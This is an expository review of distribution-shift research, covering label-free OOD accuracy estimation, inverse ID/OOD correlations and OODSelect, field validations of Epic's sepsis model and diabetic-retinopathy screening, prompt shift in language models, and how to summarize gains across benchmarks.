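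Effective robustness depends on which models are used to fit the line, and it means little where no line fits, as on Camelyon17. It also doesn't separate the accuracy drop caused by a shift from a difference in difficulty between the test sets. Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without training them on it, so their training should not have favored the original test set. They still scored lower on reproductions of that test set, so part of the usual drop probably reflects harder images.

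### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

Someone who knows a and b can predict a new model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, but fitting the line requires labeled OOD data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a substitute that needs only unlabeled OOD data. The agreement between two models is the share of inputs on which they make the same prediction, correct or not. Baek and colleagues plotted OOD agreement against ID agreement for many pairs of neural networks, again on a probit scale.

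On shifts where out-of-distribution accuracy was linearly related to in-distribution accuracy across models, agreement between models showed the same kind of relationship, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When the correlation for accuracy was weak, the correlation for agreement was also weak.

| Shift | Accuracy: slope, intercept | Accuracy: R² | Agreement: slope, intercept | Agreement: R² |
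|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |

A user can therefore fit the line for agreement, check that it fits well, and apply its slope and intercept to a model's ID accuracy. For example, a model with 60% ID accuracy on FMoW is at 0.253 on the probit scale. The agreement line gives 0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.121, or an OOD accuracy of 54.8%. The accuracy line, which needs OOD labels, gives 53.1%. Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 points on datasets where agreement is on the line.

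The match between the two lines appears only for neural networks, and no one has fully explained it. It can't hold for every shift, because unlabeled data can't reveal a change in P(y|x). Therefore, only if a shift resembles those on which researchers have checked the method with labels is a good fit for agreement evidence that the estimate is reliable.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways of predicting OOD performance without OOD labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A correlation of 1 means the scores put the models in the correct order, and −1 means they reverse it. Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if this correlation exceeds 0.7.

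The table shows some of the results. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds a confidence threshold and predicts accuracy as the share of test examples on which the model's confidence is above it.

| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | Number of effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial corruptions) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| RxRx1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 6 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
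| CivilComments | 0.81 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and ATC on 19, but they failed on several of the shifts closest to real applications. On Camelyon17, the model with the highest agreement-based score would tend to be one of the worse models.

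The methods did especially badly under subpopulation shift, where the test set was the group on which models usually do worst. In CelebA, for example, most people with blond hair in the training data are women, and models often classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, so an estimate based on confidence is high where the model is wrong. Small or narrow test sets don't seem to be the cause, since the average rank correlation stayed between 0.64 and 0.79 when Yu and colleagues tested five methods separately on each class of PACS.

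A high rank correlation doesn't show that a model is good enough to use. The scores could rank every model correctly while overestimating each one's accuracy by 20 points.

### Inverse correlations among more varied models

In the studies so far, ID and OOD accuracy either rise together or show no clear relation. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier researchers used models that were too similar and so missed a third pattern, in which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

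They started with ten Camelyon17 networks that differed only in their random seeds. They froze all layers except the last, then retrained that layer with ERM for 1 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), using ten new seeds each time. This gave 1,000 models. They also retrained it with a method that produces 24 classifiers at once and penalizes them for responding to the same features:

loss = classification loss + λ Σ ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h)

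Here h is the set of features from the frozen layers, ∇g_i(h) is the direction in which classifier i is most sensitive to them, and the sum covers all pairs of classifiers and all training images. The penalty is high when two classifiers are sensitive in the same direction.

For nearly all ten networks, longer training with ERM raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The pattern was clearer among the more varied classifiers, which covered a much wider range. Among these, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

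Teney and colleagues then showed how a study could miss these downward trends. When they plotted only the ERM models trained for 10 epochs, with all ten networks together, the trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Another large study had reported the same vertical pattern.

The ERM models showed the same trend as the varied classifiers, but over a narrower range. This matters because one could object that nobody would deploy a model trained to differ from others at the cost of ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues also tested five further datasets using only ordinary methods, such as ERM, class balancing and mixup, and found inverse correlations on four of them. On a dataset of research papers and on Waterbirds, whose photos combine birds with misleading backgrounds, the epoch with the best ID accuracy was often not the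 one with the best OOD accuracy.

When ID and OOD accuracy are inversely correlated across models, choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy will miss the best OOD models, as happened with IRM on Colored MNIST in the DomainBed study.

### What a positive line cannot test

Higher ID accuracy often goes with higher OOD accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line, which may be surprising if models often rely on spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude that most benchmarks don't contain shifts that would make such reliance harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

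Suppose that in a version of Colored MNIST, a digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain, while its color gives the right label 90% of the time in training. Three models rely on color to different degrees. The table shows their accuracy in training and in two possible test domains.

| Share of digits that the model classifies by color | Training (color right 90% of the time) | Mild shift (80%) | Reversed shift (10%) |
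|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Half | 82.5 | 77.5 | 42.5 |
| All | 90.0 | 80.0 | 10.0 |

Under the mild shift, the model that relies entirely on color loses 10 points but is still the most accurate. ID and OOD accuracy rise together, so the plot shows no problem. Under the reversed shift, the models' accuracy ranking reverses. In this example, the ranking changes when color is right less than 75% of the time, because relying on color is then less accurate than relying on shape.

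Results on Colored MNIST show the same contrast. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), the baseline methods had high accuracy in the two domains where color and label were related in the same direction, and poor accuracy in the domain where the relation was reversed. Adding a training domain with the reversed relation brought the accuracies much closer together, while adding another with the usual relation didn't solve the problem.

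Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, and only a few were suitable for testing reliance on spurious correlations. They recommend finding more suitable datasets by looking for events that changed the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

This criticism affects how to read comparisons between ERM and specialized methods. If using spurious correlations raises a model's score on a benchmark, ERM can outscore a method such as IRM even when IRM does what it was designed to do. The benchmark may still be the right one for measuring average accuracy. If a hospital's future patients resemble the test data, a model that uses a correlation that still holds among them will be more accurate on average, though that average may include patients for whom the correlation fails.

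### Searching for the examples that an average hides

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cases inside standard test sets. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of the OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse:

1. Train many models on the same ID data and record their ID accuracies. The study used 710 to 4,200 models per dataset, with different designs, starting weights and hyperparameters.
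2. Test every model on every OOD example. Record the results in a matrix Z with one row per model and one column per example, where Z_ij is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 otherwise.
3. Choose a subset size S and give each example a weight s_j between 0 and 1. The accuracy of model i on the subset is Σ_j Z_ij s_j / Σ_j s_j.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimize corr(ID accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)². The first term favors a negative correlation, and the second keeps the total weight close to S.
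5. Measure the correlation again on models that had no part in choosing the subset.

Ideally, each weight would be 0 or 1, but there are too many possible subsets to check them all. Allowing values in between makes gradient descent possible, though it doesn't guarantee the best subset. The accuracies are on a probit scale. For each dataset, 60% of the models determine the weights, 20% help to choose the search settings, and the last 20% provide the reported correlation.

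Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the search for many subset sizes. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset they list with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, along with two controls of the same size. One control is a random subset, and the other contains the examples that models misclassified most often.

| Dataset | Subset size (share of OOD data) | All OOD data | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
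|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (75%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 (50%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (40%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (25%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| VLCS | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
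| PACS | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The percentages are rounded, and Salaudeen and colleagues give slightly different ones elsewhere, such as 77% for the X-rays, 30% for Terra Incognita and 8% for PACS.

The high correlations for all Camelyon17 data may not contradict Miller and colleagues, who found no linear trend there, because the test sets and models differ. These two hospitals supplied 129,838 and 146,722 images, while the usual WILDS test set has 85,054. The choice of models matters because a few very inaccurate ones can produce a high correlation even if the others show little pattern.

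### Does the search create the pattern?

A search for a negative correlation might find one in any data. The random subsets can't rule this out, because they weren't selected for their correlation. They show only that a smaller test set doesn't by itself reverse the correlation.

The held-out models are a better check, because if the search had only exploited accidents in how particular models classified particular images, the correlation should not stay negative for other models. For the X-rays, it stayed negative even when the models used to choose the subset and those used to test it came from different network families, although it was then weaker. So there are X-rays that more accurate models systematically get wrong more often than less accurate models do.

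The size of a subset is easier to misread. Suppose that model B has higher ID accuracy than model A, and we test both on 1,000 OOD examples. Both are right or both are wrong on 600, only B is right on 300, and only A is right on 100, so B is ahead by 200 overall. If we keep the first 600, the 100 that only A gets right, and 99 of the 300 that only B gets right, B is behind by one example on a subset of 799, almost 80% of the data. But B does worse than A on only 100 examples, or 10% of the data. The subset with 75% of the X-rays can likewise include many on which better models do just as well or better, so the figure doesn't mean that better models do worse on three-quarters of patients.

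A stricter threshold still leaves 45,000 X-rays, or 63% of the data, and the correlation on this subset is −0.91. With more images, the correlation rises to about zero at 60,000 and 0.46 at 65,000.

Another possible explanation is that OODSelect just collects hard examples. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the correlation for the most misclassified examples is near zero, but this isn't true at every subset size. For the 7,500 hardest X-rays it is −0.44, and for the 500 hardest images from Camelyon17's hospital 5 it is −0.51. At the sizes in the table, difficulty clearly can't explain the results for the X-rays, CivilComments or Camelyon17, where the hardest examples give a positive correlation. On VLCS and Terra Incognita, however, the correlations for OODSelect's examples and the hardest examples differ by only 0.10 and 0.18, about one standard error.

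The results also depend on the correlation measure. The table uses Pearson correlation, which a few unusual models can strongly affect. Rank correlation, which is less sensitive to them, is still negative for CivilComments (−0.73), Terra Incognita (−0.54), VLCS (−0.43) and the X-rays (−0.32), but positive for PACS (0.35) and hospital 5 (0.28). The PACS subset is therefore poor evidence of a hidden failure. For hospital 5, both measures are clearly negative for a subset of 15,000 images, but the rank correlation is close to zero again for 20,000.

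Salaudeen and colleagues held out models but not examples, so we don't know whether the same pattern would appear in new X-rays. OODSelect produces a list of images but no rule for recognizing similar ones. A clinical description could supply such a rule, which is one reason it matters whether the selected patients have something in common.

There is some evidence that they do. The share of X-rays with no abnormal finding is almost the same in the subset (39%) as in the full data (38%), so a change in label frequencies is not the explanation. But the label "Pleural Other", which refers to the lining of the lungs, applies to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full data. This difference looks small because the subset contains most of the data. The figures imply that only about 38% of the excluded X-rays have this label. The subset also differs from the full data in sex, race and the presence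 of support devices.

The "Pleural Other" figure seems too high for a residual category, though. If 38% of patients have no finding and 61% have "Pleural Other", almost every patient with a finding has that one, so the label may not mean what its name suggests. A more direct test would be to plot accuracy on all patients with a particular condition against ID accuracy.

The evidence of a common theme is weaker for the other datasets. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, but some overlap is expected because the search used the same models and examples each time. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked language and vision-language models to describe what set the chosen images apart. The answers included frost and motion blur for Terra Incognita, which is plausible, but also "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, a collection of ordinary photographs. The researchers acknowledge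 that this approach gave inconsistent results.

Vision-language models that had no further training on the source domains did not show the inverse pattern. Their accuracies on the ID data and on the selected subsets were positively correlated on every dataset tested, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. This fits the idea that the other models learned something harmful from the source data. But Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating the positive correlations as evidence of robustness, because neither set of images is really in-distribution for these models, or both may have been in their pre-training data.

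Salaudeen and colleagues have published the large subsets and recommend that researchers test new methods on them as well as on the full datasets. Their experiments don't show whether methods designed to resist spurious correlations would beat ERM on the subsets.

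## Evidence from systems in use

The studies described so far tested models on data collected and labeled in advance. A model in service is also used on cases that its test set may have left out, such as a photo too blurred to read or a patient whose doctor has already started treatment. Field studies can show how much such cases matter, but they rarely change one thing at a time, so the cause of a drop in accuracy often remains uncertain.

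### A sepsis alert at a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, supplies hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

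In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

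The two tests differed in more than the hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic took its labels from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The gap of 13 to 20 points therefore reflects a new hospital, later years, different labels and different timing, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

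Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients. Retraining on local data might well have helped. But calibration in the narrow sense (rescaling the scores or moving the alert threshold) can't raise the AUROC, because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

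A second Michigan study, from 2024, covered 77,000 adults at the same health system, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), and found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time with predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% with data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with predictions from before a blood culture was ordered. The researchers suspect that the model's inputs partly encode clinicians' own suspicions. If so, the model looked most accurate when clinicians already suspected sepsis and needed it least. Training for robustness to new hospitals would not have fixed this, because the accuracy fell without any change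 of hospital.

Results at one hospital also don't reliably predict results at others. External tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model have given AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. With only nine hospitals, it is hard to tell which of these factors matters.

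### Changes that nobody planned for

A model can also lose accuracy at the hospital where it was trained. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), the technical supplement to a STAT News investigation, describes replicas of commercial sepsis models. The replicas were trained on a public dataset of hospital records. Only some of them deteriorated, but the AUROC of one, a neural network using Epic's features, fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade.

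Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (2022) traces the decline to two events. In 2015 the hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, switched to new diagnostic codes, which changed how it recorded risk factors for sepsis. It also acquired other hospitals, which brought in many suburban patients. Both causes are plausible, though it isn't clear how much of the decline each one explains. The new codes altered the model's inputs even though the patients hadn't changed, so updating the software that reads the codes might have fixed that part of the decline.

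COVID-19 was a more sudden change, and no benchmark assembled in 2019 could have included it. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens*, it altered the mix of patients enough to make Epic's alert ineffective.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. The company now recommends training the model on each hospital's own data before use, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The new version also predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on signs of infection and organ failure.

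Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested an updated proprietary sepsis prediction model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, immediately after each had introduced it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
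|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hospital | Tertiary | Tertiary | Academic and community | Safety-net |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
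| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These AUROCs are in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from three sites, but they still differ by 10 points across sites. Because every site had tuned the model on its own past patients, the difference can't be read as a loss from moving a model between hospitals. Some test populations were probably harder. Wong and colleagues suspect that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins during a hospital stay, and that tertiary hospitals, which take the most complex cases, have more of these patients. The table fits that explanation, but four sites are too few to confirm it.

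The threshold varied even more than the AUROC. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of flagged patients had sepsis there than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

The excluded patients met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases.

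The first version of Epic's sepsis model, which ran in the background at the same sites, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version scored higher at every site. How much local training contributed is unknown, because Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and no site tried the new version without local training. The test also favored the new version because it used the definition of sepsis that version was trained to predict.

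### Retinal screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but a photo of the retina can reveal the damage early. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared a deep learning algorithm with human graders on 25,326 photos from Thailand's national screening program. The algorithm detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the human graders. Its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly cleared, was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders. The test included only photos clear enough to assess.

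In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics to study what happened when such a system came into daily use. Image quality and each clinic's workflow affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. A test on only gradable photos leaves out the effect of unusable ones. If 20 of every 100 photos were unusable, for example, the system could be almost perfect on the other 80, and the clinic would still have to retake 20 photos or send those patients to a specialist.

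The value of the system also depends on what it replaces. Beede and colleagues report that nurses assessed each photo before sending it to an ophthalmologist, and that some nurses were better at assessing photos than others. The same model could therefore help one clinic more than another even if it were equally accurate at both. Beede and colleagues identified these problems by observation and didn't estimate how much each one reduces accuracy.

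Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later tested a system prospectively in several Thai primary-care clinics, with retina specialists checking every image. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% needed a referral, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as retinal disease. So the system can work well in clinics, but a health service can't work out from its accuracy alone how many specialist appointments it will need.

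Two studies from India show how far results can differ within one country. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom Google's system had screened. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases, with a specificity of 96.4%, and graded the cases it missed as moderate disease rather than healthy. Several of the researchers work for Google, but the random sample from routine use makes this stronger evidence than a test on selected images.

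The other study, *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, tested a different algorithm, trained on photos that hospital experts took of dilated pupils with tabletop cameras. In the study, field workers photographed 11,199 people across 20 regions with handheld cameras and without dilating their pupils. The algorithm found only 63% of the cases that needed referral, and about 70% of its referrals were wrong. It also classified 35% of the ungradable images as gradable. Image quality is the most likely cause, but the camera, pupil dilation, photographers and patients all changed at once, so the study doesn't show which change reduced performance most.

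### Other models tested at outside hospitals

Choosing a different model doesn't always prevent a drop in performance on data from a new source. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) tested an interpretable model and several standard ones on mammograms from two outside sources. All of the models did worse on these mammograms, and the AUROC for predicting cancer fell by 0.12 on average.

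In another 2025 study, models for appendicitis in children also lost accuracy at a second hospital. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* attributes part of the loss to a change in the share of patients who had appendicitis. Differences in referral and record-keeping, and the effects of the pandemic, may have contributed too. Retraining showed promise but requires labels from the new hospital.

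The effect of a shift can also differ between groups of patients. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) reports that moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older and raised it by 0.07 for younger ones. Hospitals can easily recognize these groups, unlike the chest X-rays that OODSelect picked out. For the younger patients, the area under the precision–recall curve fell by 0.26 even though the AUROC rose. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the area under the precision–recall curve depends on how common the outcome is, but reporting only one would be misleading.

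### New users of language models

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how changes in what people ask affect a language model that learned from earlier prompts. They used 479,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They split the prompts by time (12 periods), by user (eight groups, based on when people started and how often they wrote), and by location (nine places).

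This gave 192 combinations of training and test data. For each one, they compared two models:

1. They fine-tuned a model on prompts and responses from the source, such as users in Tokyo.
2. They fine-tuned an "oracle" from the same base model on the same amount of data from the target, such as users in California.
3. Both models answered 100 new prompts from the target.
4. GPT-4o judged which answer was better, or called a tie.

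The experiments used three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and required 81 source-trained models. The table gives their average results. MAUVE measures how similar the source and target prompts are, and random samples of WildChat score 0.96.

| What changed | Combinations | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
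| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The "73% average loss" in the abstract is the average share of comparisons that the source-trained model lost, not a 73% fall in accuracy. A newsletter by tairc, *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use*, wrongly describes it as a performance loss. Even a model as good as the oracle would lose some comparisons. On the time shifts, for example, two equally good models would each have lost about 41%, so a loss rate of 44% is a small disadvantage. The disadvantage tended to grow as the training data became older.

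The results for user groups and places are much worse, and the measured change in prompts doesn't fully explain why. Prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high for user groups. One reason may be that both models learned from some of the same early periods in the time experiment, while the other experiments used entirely different groups or places.

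Another possible reason is that the oracle was trained on prompts from the same people who wrote the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum kept the training and test prompts separate but don't describe separating them by user. They found that heavy users often sent variations of one template. An oracle trained on some of those variations would have an advantage on the others, without being better at serving new people from the same group. Testing both models on users absent from their training data would settle this.

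The comparison with an oracle is otherwise a good design, because both models are tested on the same prompts, so a harder test set can't explain the gap. But it simulates deployment with recorded prompts and gives little evidence of how useful the answers were. The researchers also read 90 pairs of prompts and noticed that later ones tended to be longer and more specific. They present this as a source of hypotheses, so the cause of the losses is still unknown.

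### When predictions change the data

Unlike the fixed labels in a benchmark, the labels collected while a model is in use can depend on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly warns that a patient may die, doctors treat the patient, and the patient survives. The warning now looks like a false alarm, and a model retrained on this record could learn that such patients are at low risk.

I.M. Matters (2023) describes a simulation of this problem with one model that predicts mortality and another that predicts acute kidney injury. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after the kidney model had been in use. The researchers recommend recording when a prediction influences care, since most of the proposed remedies need that information.

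Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition used to judge the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 study but consider it limited, because sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived and the sites had used alerts before. But only the new version was triggering alerts during the test, so any effect would have favored it over the old one. Running both versions silently would have been fairer, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

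### Gaps in the field evidence

None of these studies compares training methods under controlled conditions, so they can't show whether domain-invariant training would have beaten ERM for sepsis at Michigan or whether self-training would have helped with retinal images from handheld cameras. Such a comparison would need several models, trained on the same source data, to run silently on the same new patients.

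The validations also cover few sites. Epic says 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, use its new sepsis model, but the largest validation covers four organizations. All four had researchers able to evaluate the model, so results may differ at hospitals without such staff.

Published studies may not be typical either. Developers have reason to publish successes, and striking failures attract attention, but a hospital that finds an unremarkable result may publish nothing. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, calls it uncommon for a model to do as well across health systems as Sepsis Watch, an alert developed at Duke University. That describes only published results, and counting unpublished tests could raise or lower the estimated success rate.

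## Summarizing results over several shifts

Most comparisons of training methods cover several shifts, and no method is best on all of them. To choose a method, a reader has to combine the scores, and which method ranks first can depend on the formula. Noisy Student and SwAV, the two adaptation methods that helped in the WILDS 2.0 experiment, are an example. The table gives their OOD gains over ERM.

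| Dataset | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| FMoW | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| Camelyon17 | +4.7 | +9.4 |
| PovertyMap (correlation) | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| GlobalWheat | −1.2 | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | −0.8 | – |

Sagawa and colleagues published the scores but not these gains or the summaries of them below, which are simple arithmetic on their rounded figures.

### Gains in different units

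Five of the six datasets have scores out of 100, but PovertyMap uses a correlation, which can't exceed 1. If we leave the correlation as it is, Noisy Student's mean gain over the six datasets is +0.9. If we multiply it by 100 to match the other scores, the drop on PovertyMap becomes 7 points and the mean gain becomes −0.2. The sign of the mean therefore depends on how we scale the correlation.

Multiplying correlations by 100 doesn't make the units equivalent, since a point of macro F1, a point of accuracy and 0.01 of correlation are still different things. Percentage changes remove the units, but they give more weight to datasets where ERM scored low. They can also change how the methods rank. On the four datasets with results for both SwAV and Noisy Student, SwAV has the higher mean gain with correlations multiplied by 100 (+0.9 against +0.2), but Noisy Student is slightly ahead with percentage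 changes (−0.1% against −0.6%).

One solution is to average over fewer datasets. Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) average accuracy over only five of the ten time-series datasets in *WOODS*, all of which test models on new domains, such as a new machine for recording brain activity or a new person using sign language. They report a dataset on electricity demand separately. Its metric is a forecasting error, for which lower is better and ERM scores 397, so averaging it with the accuracies would have produced a meaningless number.

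### Six ways to summarize

Let g_d be a method's gain over ERM on dataset d, and let D be the number of datasets. The table summarizes results on the four datasets that Noisy Student and SwAV share, with correlations multiplied by 100. The ranks are among ERM, Noisy Student and SwAV.

| Summary | Formula | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/D) Σ g_d | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Median | middle value of g_d | +1.5 | −0.9 |
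| Worst case | min g_d | −7.0 | −4.0 |
| Win count | number of datasets with g_d > 0 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Mean rank | (1/D) Σ (rank on dataset d) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

SwAV has the better mean and worst case, Noisy Student has the better median, and the other two summaries are tied.

The mean is the expected gain on a dataset picked at random from the suite, but a single large value can dominate it. For example, SwAV's mean falls from +0.9 to −1.9 when Camelyon17 is excluded.

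The median describes a typical dataset and does not depend on the size of the extremes. Noisy Student's median would still be +1.5 if its loss on PovertyMap were ten times as large. When there are few datasets, the median may not describe any of them. Here it is halfway between the changes on iWildCam (−0.1) and FMoW (+3.0).

Someone who must avoid a bad failure will care most about the worst case. But the worst case is a single result, which may be noisy, and it depends on the unit. If the correlations are left in their own unit, Noisy Student's worst result is −0.1 and SwAV's is −3.2, which reverses their order. The worst case also can't improve as datasets are added, so it penalizes methods that are run on more of them.

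Within a single dataset, the worst case is the score on the worst domain, and it can expose a failure that the mean hides. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) compared TCRI with other methods, including ARM, on the three domains of Colored MNIST. ARM adapts a model to each batch of test data.

| Method | Color–label link 90% | 80% | Reversed | Mean | Worst |
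|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.8 | 72.8 | 10.0 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| ARM | 81.9 | 74.5 | 10.2 | 55.6 | 10.2 |
| TCRI | 54.7 | 60.1 | 53.0 | 55.9 | 53.0 |

ARM and TCRI have almost the same mean but very different worst domains. ARM's higher mean comes mostly from the first domain, with no improvement on the reversed one. The task has only two classes, so random guessing would score about 50% in every domain, which is barely below TCRI's 53% and 40 points above ERM's worst case. A high worst-case score can therefore come from a model that is equally poor everywhere. Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge that their method loses accuracy when the target domains turn out to be similar to the source.

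A win count shows how often a method beats the baseline, but it treats a gain of 0.1 points the same as a gain of 9.4. In WOODS, SD (which penalizes large network outputs) beat ERM on three of five datasets but had lower mean accuracy (66.2% against 66.4%). One of its three wins was by 0.1 points, well within the noise. Counting only gains larger than the noise is better, though the count then depends on how many seeds each dataset had.

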